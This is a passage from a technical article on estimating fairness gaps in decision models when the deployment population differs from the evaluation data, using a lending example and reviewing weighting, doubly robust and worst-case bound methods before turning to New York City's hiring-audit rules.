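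The selection rate s needs no labels. If the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to, it can count its approvals in each group and find the demographic parity gap of 0.10, whether or not P(Y|X) has changed. For the other measures, it has to estimate p and j, which are 0.38 and 0.28 for group B.

### Weighting the evaluation data

Write w(x, a) for the importance weight of input x within group a, and take any quantity h that depends on a person's input and label. Since P(Y|X, A) is the same in both populations, the average of h over the group in deployment equals the average of w × h over the group in the evaluation data. To get p, set h to 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else. To get j, set it to 1 only for people who would repay and are approved. The true positive rate in deployment is therefore a ratio of two weighted averages over the evaluation data:

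true positive rate = average of w × [approved and would repay] / average of w × [would repay]

For group B, the calculation is:

| Record | People evaluated | Would repay | Weight | Weighted number who would repay | Approved among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle | 200 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| High | 400 | 320 | 0.25 | 80 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | | 380 | 280 |

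The estimate is 280/380, or 0.74, which is the true rate in the new region. The unweighted evaluation data gave 0.84.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few people count for more than the rest. The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). Here the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.45, so the 1,000 people give about as much precision as 690 equally weighted ones. This is only a rule of thumb, and for group B's true positive rate the weighted data are as precise as labels for about 760 applicants from the new region, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.05.

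### Estimating the weights with a classifier

With three kinds of record, the lender can find the weights by counting. With dozens of inputs, it can estimate them with a classifier of the kind that Tuwani and Beam trained to tell two populations apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with input x came from deployment equal the importance weight times the ratio of the deployment sample size to the original sample size. For example, if the lender pools 1,000 members of group B from each region and 400 of the 600 with middle records come from the new region, the odds are 2 to 1 and the weight is 2. If the samples differ in size, the odds differ from the weights by a constant factor, which cancels in the ratio.

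The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1. A probability of 0.98 gives odds of 49 and 0.99 gives odds of 99, so an error of one percentage point can roughly double someone's weight. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022), which estimates true and false positive rates in an unlabelled population, warns that reweighting can perform poorly when the weights are badly estimated.

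For a fairness audit, the weights must also differ by group. Suppose half the lender's applicants belong to each group, and the lender estimated one set of weights for all of them. The weights would be 1.125, 1.5 and 0.625, and both groups would appear to have a true positive rate of 0.80. The real rates are 0.84 and 0.74, so the audit would miss the gap. Adding the group to a logistic regression as one more input would not help, because it multiplies all of a group's weights by the same number, which cancels out of its true positive rate. The lender needs a separate classifier for each group, or one that lets the effect of a record depend on the group.

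### Predicting the missing labels

Instead of weighting, the lender can train a model on the old outcomes to predict each person's chance of repaying, then average its predictions over the new applicants. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, write the true positive rate in this form:

true positive rate = sum of m(x) over approved applicants / sum of m(x) over all applicants

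where m(x) is the predicted chance of repaying and both sums run over the deployment population. For group B this is (400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.8) / (500 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.8), again 280/380. With three kinds of record, the two methods do the same arithmetic in a different order. With many inputs they fail in different ways, because weighting requires a good model of how the populations differ and prediction requires a good model of who repays.

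A doubly robust estimator uses both models. It starts from the predictions and corrects them using the prediction model's errors on the evaluation data, weighted to resemble deployment. Suppose the model wrongly gives group B's middle-record applicants a 0.3 chance of repaying instead of 0.5. The predictions alone give a true positive rate of 200/300, or 0.67. But among the 200 evaluated applicants with middle records, 100 repaid and the model predicted 60. Multiplying the shortfall of 40 by the weight of 2 adds 80 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which gives 280/380 again.

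If the prediction model is right instead, its errors average zero at every record, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate is wrong too. For example, with the same faulty predictions and a weight of 1 for everyone, it would be 240/340, or 0.71.

A doubly robust estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows if at least one of the two models is right (*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, 2025). Steingrimsson and colleagues prove this for the true positive rate. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), which builds doubly robust estimators for versions of demographic parity and equal opportunity, points out that one correct model is not enough to make the usual confidence intervals reliable. They are reliable if the errors of both models shrink faster than the fourth root of the sample size grows, so that sixteen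 times as much data more than halves each error.

### Labels that past decisions hid

The examples so far assume that the lender knows whether every evaluated applicant would repay. In practice, a lender learns this only about the people it lends to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in hiring, where employers see only how the people they hired perform, and in medicine, where doctors see only the results of tests they ordered.

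Suppose that, under its old policy, the lender approved one in ten low-record applicants, half of those with middle records and everyone with a high record. Of every 1,000 evaluated members of group B, it then has outcomes for 40 with low records, 100 with middle ones and 400 with high ones, of whom 8, 50 and 320 repaid. To correct for this, it can divide each person's weight by the chance that someone with that record got a loan. The estimated true positive rate of the new rule depends on what the lender corrects for:

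| Correction | Estimated true positive rate, group B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| Covariate shift only | 0.95 |
| Selective labels only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.74 |

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, work out the theory for doing both at once. They want to know a model's average loss in the deployment population, where the loss is any measure of how far a prediction is from the outcome. Let L be the loss, D equal 1 if a person's label was recorded and 0 otherwise, and π(x) be the chance of a recorded label for someone in the evaluation population with input x. Let μ(x) be the average loss among evaluated people with input x whose labels were recorded. Then:

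deployment loss = average of μ(x) over the deployment population

= average of P_dep(x)/P_eval(x) × D/π(x) × L over the evaluation population

They need four assumptions:

- Whether a label was recorded depends only on the recorded inputs and chance, not on the outcome itself or on anything hidden that affects it.
- P(Y|X) is the same in both populations.
- Every evaluated person had at least some minimum chance of having a label recorded.
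- No input is more than some fixed number of times as common in deployment as in the evaluation population.

Ulichney and Coston say that the first two assumptions cannot be tested directly with the data. The first fails if, for example, loan officers turned away people who seemed evasive in an interview and those people were less likely to repay. Similarly, Pfohl and colleagues say that the best possible predictor learned from a biased sample still works in the full population if selection into the sample is unrelated to the label once the predictor's inputs are known.

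Their doubly robust version of the formula averages the predicted loss over the deployment population and corrects it with the weighted errors of those predictions on labelled cases. The remaining bias depends on the error of the loss model multiplied by the errors of the two weighting models, so it is small when all of them are moderately accurate. They fit these models on one part of the data and compute the estimate on another, so that overfitting does not distort it.

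### Intensive-care experiments

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital with typical patients and estimated its average error at three others. The first had younger patients and more African American patients, the second had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more whose ethnicity was listed as "other" or unknown.

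In their main experiment, Ulichney and Coston used patients' real values for 26 inputs but simulated the outcomes, so the true error was known. Older patients were at higher risk. About 30 per cent of patients in the original hospital had a recorded label, and labels were made progressively rarer for the oldest. The experiment compared four estimators: their own, one that simply weights by both corrections, a doubly robust one from *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) that corrects only for covariate shift, and one that corrects only for selective labels.

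The estimator that corrected for both covariate shift and selective labels had the smallest bias at all three new hospitals. The method that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error everywhere, and by more as the labels became more selective. The method that corrected only for selective labels was accurate at the original hospital but biased elsewhere. The evidence on total error, which includes noise as well as bias, is weaker. The covariate shift method did about as well as the combined estimator at one hospital, and the selective labels method did about as well at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. An auditor with one dataset cares about total error, so these results favour correcting for both problems but do not show that doing so always reduces total error.

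The evaluation also used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, including markers of heart strain and low blood oxygen, which the hospitals recorded only when a clinician ordered the test. For two of the four, the uncorrected error and the selective labels method gave much lower figures than the new estimator at some hospitals. We can't tell which figures are right without the results of tests that were never ordered. The first assumption also looks doubtful here, because clinicians probably order a heart test based on symptoms they see at the bedside, and the inputs were only demographics, admission details and the type of unit.

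In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston broke the assumptions one at a time. When a hidden variable affected both the outcome and whether it was recorded, every estimator became biased, though theirs and plain weighting performed best under mild violations. The same happened when P(Y|X) changed. Their estimator stayed nearly unbiased when labels were missing entirely from one tail of the evaluation population, but this is a weak test if few deployment cases are in that tail.

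### From average loss to a group's error rate

An average loss can hide a fairness gap. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and the groups are the same size, the lender's average loss rises only from 0.26 to 0.29 after the move. But group B's true positive rate falls ten percentage points behind group A's. Ulichney and Coston suggest applying their method to subgroups but do not try it, and even within one subgroup, a true positive rate is not an average loss.

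The true positive rate is a ratio of two such averages, and the formula allows any non-negative loss. To estimate the numerator within a group, an auditor can set L to 1 for people who would repay and are approved, and to 0 for everyone else. For the denominator, L is 1 for everyone who would repay and 0 otherwise. The table's figure of 0.74 is the plain weighted version of this calculation. Because the denominator is also an estimate, the margin of error has to account for error in both numbers. The pattern of weights must also vary by group. Ulichney and Coston estimated their weights with a logistic regression that included ethnicity as an input. That was fine for their purpose, but without interactions it would give every ethnic group the same pattern of weights.

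Some recent work does estimate error rates directly. Steingrimsson and colleagues cover true and false positive rates, predictive values and AUROC, and illustrate their methods on two large lung cancer screening trials. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, start from the weighted true positive rate and reduce its noise with a second model that guesses labels:

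estimate = weighted rate from true labels + ω × (rate from guessed labels in deployment − weighted rate from guessed labels in the evaluation data)

The two terms in brackets estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average and mostly reflects noise in the weighted sample. Adding a multiple of it can cancel some of that noise. Zou and colleagues choose the multiple ω from the data so that, in large samples, the result is never noisier than weighting alone, even if the guesses are poor. But unlike in a doubly robust estimator, good guesses cannot correct for bad weights. They tested the method on simulated data and wine ratings, not on groups of people. An auditor could apply it to each group separately, but none of these papers tests a method that handles group error rates, covariate shift and selective labels together.

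### Inputs missing from the evaluation data

Weighting needs overlap, because it cannot make up for people who are missing from the evaluation data. Suppose the evaluation data had contained no middle-record applicants from group B. Of every 1,000 new applicants in the group, 400 have middle records, and anywhere from none to all of them might repay. The true positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 80/180 to 480/580, or 0.44 to 0.83.

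A weighted estimate would leave out the middle-record applicants and return 0.44, the lowest possible value, with no sign that anyone was missing. A prediction model would have to extrapolate to these applicants. If it assumed that the chance of repaying rises evenly from low to high records, it would predict 0.5 for them and give the right answer, 0.74, but the auditor couldn't confirm that prediction with the evaluation data. So an auditor should check which deployment inputs have few or no counterparts in the evaluation data before computing any estimate.

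Selective labels cause the same failure if past decisions were automatic for some applicants. If the lender has always refused low-record applicants, their chance of repaying is unknown, and group B's true positive rate could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The positive predictive value is still 0.56, because it depends only on the people the rule approves. The lender can therefore estimate the gap in predictive parity but not the gap in equal opportunity.

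### Weights dominated by a few cases

Even finite weights can be too large to give a useful estimate. In the selective labels example, the combined weights are 12.5 for low records, 4 for middle ones and 0.25 for high ones. With these weights, the 540 people with outcomes give only about as much precision as 127 equally weighted people. The 8 low-record borrowers who repaid represent 100 people in the new region. If 6 or 10 of the 40 low-record borrowers had repaid instead, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated true positive rate would have been 0.79 or 0.69.

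Weighting shrinks the effective sample further when more inputs shift. Suppose one input follows a bell curve of the same width in both populations, with centres d standard deviations apart. The average squared weight is then e^(d²), so the effective share of the sample is 78 per cent for a shift of half a standard deviation, 37 per cent for one and 2 per cent for two. With ten independent inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation, it is 8 per cent. Rezaei and colleagues cite slightly shifted bell curves as a case where the error from weighting is unbounded. This seems too strong, since the average squared weight is finite, but the loss of effective sample is severe when many inputs shift.

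Auditors often limit large weights or shrink all of them towards 1. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows why this can help when training a model on data with groups in the wrong proportions. The full correction is right in the limit of unlimited data, but a partial correction gives a lower expected error in a finite sample, especially when one group is small. In a fairness audit, however, shrinking pulls the estimate back towards its value in the evaluation population. If the lender moved group B's weights halfway to 1, the effective sample size would rise from 69 to 90 per cent of the actual sample. But the group's estimated true positive rate would be 0.80, and the gap with group A would appear less than half its real size.

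### Small groups and unrecorded membership

Every step above has to work within each group, so the smallest group limits how reliable the estimate is. Even if the weights are known exactly, the margin of error on group B's true positive rate is 0.05 with 1,000 evaluated members and 0.10 with 250, which is as large as the gap itself. In practice, a small group also leaves less data for estimating its weights and prediction model.

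A lender that does not know which group each new applicant belongs to might guess from their records, using the share of group B among evaluated people with the same record. But that share can change under covariate shift, which fixes only the chance of the label for people with a given input and group. Suppose the new region has 2,000 applicants, half from each group, of whom 900 have low records, 600 middle and 500 high. In the evaluation data, half of the people with each record belonged to group B, so the lender would assume the same here. It would estimate a selection rate of 0.55 for both groups and find no gap, although the true rates are 0.60 and 0.50. If the lender knows only the group sizes and the total number of applicants with each record, group B's selection rate could be anything from 0.10 to 1. Without membership data, even demographic parity can only be estimated, and the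 estimate depends on strong assumptions.

### When to label a sample from deployment

Labelling some deployment cases removes the need to assume that P(Y|X) is stable, but a small labelled sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the lender labelled 200 random applicants from group B, about 76 would be people who would repay, and the true positive rate estimated from those 76 would have a margin of error of about 0.10. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between groups A and B, the lender would need about 570 labelled applicants from each group.

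Unlabelled cases can reduce the number of labels needed. Gao and Gronsbell take a small random sample with labels and a much larger set without them, both from the same population. Within each group, they use the labelled people to predict the label from the score and decision of the model being evaluated and from other variables such as age. They then average the predictions over the unlabelled people. Because the prediction model always includes the score and the decision, the estimate approaches the truth in large samples even if the prediction model has the wrong form.

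In an audit of a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, 872 patients had labels and another 28,766 had none. A method that used both sets of patients cut the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5 per cent compared with using the labelled patients alone. That is like getting the same precision with 43.5 per cent fewer labels. Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate differed significantly between the groups. In a simulation with only 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the method's confidence intervals were too narrow, but no more so than those of the other methods.

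Their simulations also tested an older method that needs fewer labels because it assumes a particular relation between scores and labels. When that assumption failed, the method's estimates were precise but biased. With 400 labels, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true gap in true positive rates only about 70 per cent of the time. With 1,000 labels, they contained it less than 40 per cent of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

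The same applies to weighting under covariate shift. In the earlier example, where the lender doesn't record job security, weighting predicts that 68 per cent of group B's approved borrowers will repay, but only 55 per cent will. More evaluation data would not reduce this error of 13 percentage points. The outcomes of 100 randomly chosen approved borrowers from the new region would usually reveal it, because the margin of error would be 10 points.

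If nobody can follow up individuals, a known base rate can partly make up for the missing labels. Steingrimsson and colleagues assume that the odds of a positive label change by the same factor at every input, and choose the factor that reproduces the deployment population's overall rate. Suppose the lender learns from a credit bureau that 35 per cent of group B's applicants in the new region would repay. The factor is then about 0.64, and the estimated positive predictive value is 0.58, much closer to the true 0.55. But the estimated true positive rate rises from 0.76 to 0.80, further from the true 0.75, because the odds did not change by the same factor at every input.

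The choice between weighting and collecting labels depends on whether the model is in use yet and how much effort labeling takes. Before a model is in use, there may be no deployment outcomes to collect, in which case weighting is the only option. Once it is in use, labels are worth collecting where overlap is poor, where the weights are extreme or where there is specific reason to doubt that P(Y|X) is stable. In medicine, labeling mostly takes expert time. Gao and Gronsbell estimate 2 to 15 minutes for an image and up to 10 minutes for a discharge summary, so 1,000 summaries could take up to 167 hours.

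The labelled sample does not have to be a simple random one. Zou and colleagues give the example of a rare disease, where testing people whose inputs suggest a higher risk is more efficient. Because the auditor sets each person's chance of being tested, the auditor knows the weights exactly, and selection depends only on the inputs by design.

To get a label for a low-record applicant, a lender has to make a loan that it expects to go bad. If it approved a random one in ten of group B's 500 low-record applicants, about 40 of the 50 loans would default, but it would learn the repayment rate of all 500 to within about 0.11. If it had always refused such applicants before, that estimate would narrow the possible range of group B's true positive rate from 0.36–1 to about 0.64–0.86.

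## How large can the fairness gap become when the shift is only partly known?

A lender that has not yet entered a region has no applications from it to weight or label. It may know only roughly, from experience elsewhere, how different the applicants are likely to be. It can then ask how large the fairness gap could be, in the worst case, among all populations that differ from the evaluation population by no more than a given amount.

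### A limit on the demographic parity gap

Chen and colleagues measure the size of a shift by the variance of the importance weights within each group, which is zero if the group's inputs do not change. For group B, whose weights are 1.25, 2 and 0.25, the variance is 0.45.

A group's new selection rate is the average of w × d over its evaluated members, where w is the weight and d the decision. Its old rate is the average of d. Because the weights average 1, the difference between the two is a covariance:

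change in selection rate = average of (w − 1) × d = covariance of w and d

A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The decision is 0 or 1 and averages β, the group's old selection rate, so its variance is β(1 − β). Therefore

size of the change ≤ √(β(1 − β) × variance of w)

For group B this is √(0.24 × 0.45), or 0.33. The true change was a fall of 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.50.

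The gap between two groups can grow by at most the sum of the limits on each group's change. The lender's old gap was zero and group A's records did not change, so the new gap can be at most 0.33. If group A's records could shift by the same amount as the other group's, the new gap could be at most 0.66.

The limit is so far above the true change because the variance does not show which inputs became more common. Most of group B's variance comes from middle records replacing high ones, which does not affect the approval rate because the lender approves both. A mix of 73 per cent low records, 9 per cent middle and 18 per cent high also has a variance of 0.45, but the lender would approve only 27 per cent of the group. An auditor who knows only the variance therefore cannot give a limit smaller than 0.33.

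The formula gives its largest value when β is 0.5, so Chen and colleagues conclude that fairness is most sensitive to shifts when a group's selection rate is near one half. This is true of differences between selection rates but not of their ratios. With the same variance of 0.45, a selection rate of 0.05 could rise to 0.20, which an auditor using the 80 per cent rule would see as a fourfold change.

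The derivation does not use the label, so the limit holds even if P(Y|X) changes. The corresponding limit under label shift is much tighter, because only the base rate within a group can vary freely, while covariate shift allows any new mix of inputs. If group B's base rate can change by at most 0.12, the limit is 0.058, which equals the fall in the selection rate in the label shift example.

### Applicants who respond to the rule

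Chen and colleagues also apply the formula to applicants who try to meet a lender's threshold. Suppose a group's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone at or above a threshold τ. Applicants less than m below the threshold try to improve. The closer they are, the more likely they are to succeed, and those who succeed end up slightly above the threshold. The variance of the weights is then 2m/3, so the limit on the change is √(τ(1 − τ) × 2m/3).

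If τ is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the limit is 0.13, and the selection rate actually rises by m/2, or 0.05. The paper's statement of this result omits the square root, which would give a limit of 0.017. That is smaller than the true change, so the square root is needed.

If both groups have the same m, both selection rates rise by 0.05 and the gap does not change, even though the two limits add up to 0.26. The example is a covariate shift only if the applicants' improvement is real, which Chen and colleagues assume. If applicants only learn to look better on paper, people just above the threshold become less likely to repay, so P(Y|X) changes too.

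### Why true positive rates are harder

The covariance argument does not apply directly to the true positive rate, because a change in the inputs affects both the numerator and the denominator. Chen and colleagues use geometry instead. They treat a group's input distribution as a vector with one dimension for each possible input, so the true positive rate is the ratio of the vector's lengths along two fixed directions. Limiting how far the vector can move limits the range of this ratio. The gap is largest when one group's rate is at the top of its range and the other's is at the bottom. They admit that the resulting formula is hard to interpret. It also allows some impossible shifts, because it does not prevent an input from having a negative share.

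With only three kinds of record, the lender does not need the geometry, because it can search all the mixes whose weights have a variance of at most 0.45. If the chance of repaying at each record stays the same, group B's rates could be:

| Rate for group B | Evaluation | After the shift in the example | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.93 |
| True positive rate | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 0.98 |
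| False positive rate | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.80 |

The shift in the example is almost the worst one possible for the positive predictive value but almost harmless for the false positive rate. Knowing only a limit on the size of the shift is therefore little help in predicting which measure it will distort.

### Comparison with census data

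Chen and colleagues tested the limits on real shifts using 1,599,229 records for the census income task, covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018, and compared men with women. For each state, they tried many combinations of thresholds for the two groups. They then applied the models to another state in the same year, or applied models from 2014 to 2018 data from the same state.

They first used a statistical test to decide which limit to apply. Between states, four variables (type of employer, hours worked, sex and race) differed far more than the label did, so they used the covariate shift limits. Between years, the label changed more than any input, so they used the label shift limit. The second choice is doubtful because a change in the label could also come from concept drift, which rising wages would produce.

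The results were mixed:

- For moves between states, the covariate shift limit on the demographic parity gap was useful only for some combinations of thresholds.
- For the same moves, the limit on the equal opportunity gap was higher than the true gap, as it should be, and it was tighter for the more accurate models.
- For moves between years, the label shift limit on the demographic parity gap was also higher than the true change, but of the same order of magnitude.

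Chen and colleagues conclude that the limits are informative even when the assumptions hold only approximately. However, they tested the limits with data from both populations, so they could measure how far the inputs had moved. An auditor who needs a worst-case limit would have to guess the size of the shift.

### Limits based on distance

Importance weights cannot describe a shift to inputs that never occur in the evaluation data. If the lowest credit score among evaluated applicants is 450 and a new applicant scores 449, overlap fails and the weight is infinite, although the two scores are nearly the same. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance that people's inputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a one-point change in score counts as a small shift.

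Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst fairness gap over all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the evaluation data, with one important restriction. They call a model certified if this worst-case gap is below a tolerance. Their method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

The worst shift moves people just across the decision boundary, because that changes the most decisions for the least movement. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more, and nobody's score can change by more than 10 points. Only decisions about applicants within 10 points of the threshold can then change. If that range contains 3 per cent of group A who were refused and 5 per cent of group B who were approved, the demographic parity gap in favour of group A can grow by up to 0.08.

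If the limit applies to the average movement instead, moving a person uses up more of the limit the further they are from the boundary, and changes the gap more if they belong to a smaller group. The worst shift starts with the people whose move changes the gap most relative to the distance, and continues until it reaches the limit. A computer can find this shift quickly once it knows everyone's distance from the boundary, which is easy to calculate for a linear model and harder for a neural network.

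Small groups are hard to certify. Ehyaei and colleagues give a simple sufficient test that divides the share of all people near the boundary by the smaller group's share of the population. If 2 per cent of applicants are near the boundary and the smaller group makes up 10 per cent, the test allows for an increase of up to 0.20 in the gap.

The certificate also depends on whether there are people right next to the boundary. With the version of the distance used in the paper's experiments, the worst-case increase grows with the square of the distance if the space around the boundary is empty, and with the distance to the power of two thirds otherwise. For a distance of 0.01, these terms are 0.0001 and about 0.05, before multiplying by constants that depend on the data. Lending thresholds usually have applicants on both sides, so the second case applies.

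### What the distance-based audit leaves out

Ehyaei and colleagues hold each person's group and label fixed when their inputs change, so every distribution they consider has the same group sizes and group base rates as the evaluation data. This excludes the lender's move to a new region, where group B's base rate fell from 0.50 to 0.38. It also excludes any other shift that changes a group's base rate, which includes most covariate shifts and some label shifts.

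The set includes shifts in which P(Y|X) changes. Suppose group B has 1,000 applicants, and 50 who would repay drop from middle to low records. The group's true positive rate falls from 0.84 to 0.74, as it did in the covariate shift example, but the base rate stays at 0.50 and the chance that someone with a middle record repays falls from 0.50 to 0.33. A certificate could protect the lender against this change and still fail after a covariate shift of similar size.

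The experiments mainly concern sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues took eight datasets, including census income, medical spending and law school admissions, and repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from each. Fairness measures varied widely between samples even when the model stayed the same, especially in a dataset of home equity loan applications. An audit of 1,000 people can therefore be quite inaccurate even without a shift.

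They then drew 1,000 people from the loan data and trained a model on them, 10,000 times. Each time, they compared the gap in the sample, the gap in the full dataset, and the worst-case gap within a distance of 0.01. The worst-case gap was usually at least as large as the gap in the full dataset, as the theory predicts. But the samples came from that same dataset, so the experiment does not show how the certificate performs when a model is used on a different population.

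The proof also probably requires a larger distance than this experiment allowed. The distance must exceed α/√N, where N is the sample size and α is a constant whose formula includes a factor of 48. With 1,000 people and a distance of 0.01, α would have to be below 0.32. The method may well work better than its proof guarantees, but the evidence for that would come from the experiment.

### When only the group sizes change

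A limit on the fairness gap can be much tighter if the auditor knows what kind of shift to expect. Taturyan and colleagues define a model as fair if its predictions stay stable under a chosen class of changes to the data. Demographic parity corresponds to stability under demographic shift, in which only the sizes of the groups change. Equal opportunity corresponds to stability when the groups' shares of the people with the positive label change. Under that shift, the overall true positive rate changes in proportion to the equal opportunity gap.

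Stability in this sense does not protect against covariate shift within a group. The lender's model was perfectly stable in the evaluation population, where it approved the same share of each group, but a gap of 0.10 opened when group B's records changed.

Taturyan and colleagues explain why they did not allow every distribution within some distance of the data. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose the two groups are equal in size in the data, and the auditor wants to allow for one making up 10 to 90 per cent of the deployment population. The limit on the divergence must then be at least 0.37. If the groups stay equal in size, the change in group B's records has a divergence of only about 0.13, so the limit would admit that shift and many worse ones. The worst case would mostly reflect changes the auditor never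 meant to consider.

One training method combines models fitted to versions of the data with different group sizes, so that the overall selection rate stays close to a chosen target for any mix of groups. When it was trained on Californian census data and tested in 11 other states, its overall rate stayed closer to the target than that of any other method tested. Two established methods for enforcing fairness drifted below the target in states with a larger share of white residents. The new method's rate still varied somewhat between states, because the states differ in more than the sizes of their groups. On an older census income dataset, it also lost more accuracy than the other methods when it had to keep the demographic parity gap small.

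Most lenders care more about the gap between groups, which demographic shift does not change, than about the overall selection rate. The result is most useful to an organisation with a fixed number of places to fill, or to a regulator who wants the overall rate to be predictable.

### Training for the worst case

Rezaei and colleagues had earlier built the worst case into training, using a game in which one player chooses the predictions and an adversary chooses the label probabilities that make those predictions look worst. The adversary's probabilities have to match certain averages in the labelled data. The game also penalises the gap in true positive rates that the adversary's labels imply for the deployment population.

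The method needs unlabelled inputs from the deployment population to measure how the inputs have shifted, so the uncertainty is about the labels. Chen and colleagues instead assume that P(Y|X) is fixed and the inputs may shift in any way within the limit.

In the basic version of the game, without the fairness penalty, the model multiplies a person's predicted log-odds by P_eval(x)/P_dep(x), the inverse of the importance weight. This makes its predictions less certain for kinds of people who are rarer in the labelled data than in deployment. If an input is twice as common in deployment as in the labelled data, a prediction of 0.80 becomes 0.67, other things being equal.

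Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on four small datasets, each with three strengths of artificial covariate shift, and averaged the results over ten random samplings for each setting. The method had the smallest gap in true positive rates in 10 of the 12 settings. But on data about reoffending, the artificial shift itself made predictions fairer, and some methods that ignored either fairness or the shift did about as well. On one dataset, the results depended heavily on the estimated ratios between the two input distributions. The smallest dataset had 452 people, with about 180 in each deployment sample, so the measured gaps were noisy.

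Singh and colleagues (2021) chose input features for which the fairness gap would stay stable, which required knowing the causal structure of the problem. Havaldar and colleagues (2023) instead used a small unlabelled sample from deployment in training the model to represent the groups similarly while limiting its uncertainty about the new inputs.

Later tests of fairness training on real shifts between populations have been discouraging. Ding and colleagues' adjusted income models could still violate parity in other states, and Schrouff and colleagues' corrected intensive-care model had a larger fairness gap between age groups in cardiac units than the uncorrected one. Those models were corrected using only the original population, so the results do not refute methods designed for covariate shift, but they do show that an artificial shift is a weak substitute for a real one. Rezaei and colleagues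 themselves called for more evaluation on data with natural biases.

### Choosing the limit

The bound depends on how far the inputs will move, which is often no easier to determine than the fairness gap itself. The lender can still use the formula to find how small a shift could cause trouble. If it can tolerate a demographic parity gap of 0.10, and only group B's inputs might change, the bound guarantees this only if the variance of the weights is at most 0.01/0.24, or 0.042. A normally distributed input reaches that variance when its mean moves by one fifth of a standard deviation. If the input is the score on which the lender decides, such a move could lower group B's selection rate from 0.60 to 0.52. This drop of 0.08 is fairly close to the bound of 0.10, so even a modest shift can matter.

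With many inputs, the bound is often too loose to be useful. If ten independent inputs each move by half a standard deviation, the variance of the weights is about 11 and the bound on the change in the selection rate is 1.6, although a rate cannot change by more than 1. The lender can get a tighter bound by calculating the weights from the score alone, since its decision depends on the inputs only through the score. The bound based on the score is never larger than the one based on all the inputs. If the inputs count equally, and five of them push the score up while the other five push it down by the same amount, the distribution of scores does not change and the bound falls to zero.

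A lender with branches in several regions could also measure the shifts between them and use the largest as its limit for a new region. This is reasonable if the new region resembles the old ones. Shifts between years would be a poor guide to shifts between places, because Ding and colleagues found that the demographic parity gap barely changed over four years but varied substantially between states.

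The largest risk comes from changes that no limit on the inputs can rule out. In the concept drift example, the variance of the weights was zero, so the bounds that assume covariate shift would allow no change, but group B's positive predictive value fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Chen and colleagues also warn that an auditor who expects both covariate shift and label shift cannot simply combine the bounds for each, because the result depends on the distributions in between.

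A worst-case bound can therefore give the lender a reason to go ahead if the limit on the shift is credible, P(Y|X) is stable and the largest possible gap is acceptable. If that gap is unacceptable, the model may still be fair, but the lender needs to know more. For demographic parity, the lender could estimate each group's selection rate to within about 0.05 from about 400 unlabelled applications per group in the new region, without assuming any limit on the shift.

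## Do fairness tests now in use measure the population that the system serves?

They often measure only part of it. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring software, but an employer may rely on an audit based mostly on data about other employers' applicants. The European Union will require test data to suit the people and places a system is meant for, but it has postponed this rule until December 2027. Developers of language models usually test for bias with prompts that researchers wrote, which may have little in common with what users type.

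### What New York City's audit calculates

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and either replaces an employer's judgement or outweighs the other factors in the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

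The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the selection rate, here the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

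In the rule's example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 per cent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate in the formula with what the city calls the scoring rate. This is the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample.

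An impact ratio is demographic parity written as a ratio, and it requires no labels. An employer that knows its applicants' sex and ethnicity can calculate it as soon as the tool has screened them, without waiting to learn who would have done the job well. So employers have less reason than the lender to use results from another population, unless they have never used the tool.

Auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the federal 80 per cent rule, but Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law requires no specific action if an audit finds a disparity. Any consequences would come from separate laws against discrimination.

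### Whose applicants the audit may include

The rule distinguishes historical data, which employers collect while using the tool on real candidates, from test data, which is everything else. What an employer may rely on depends on how long it has used the tool:

| Employer's situation | Data it may rely on |
|---|---|
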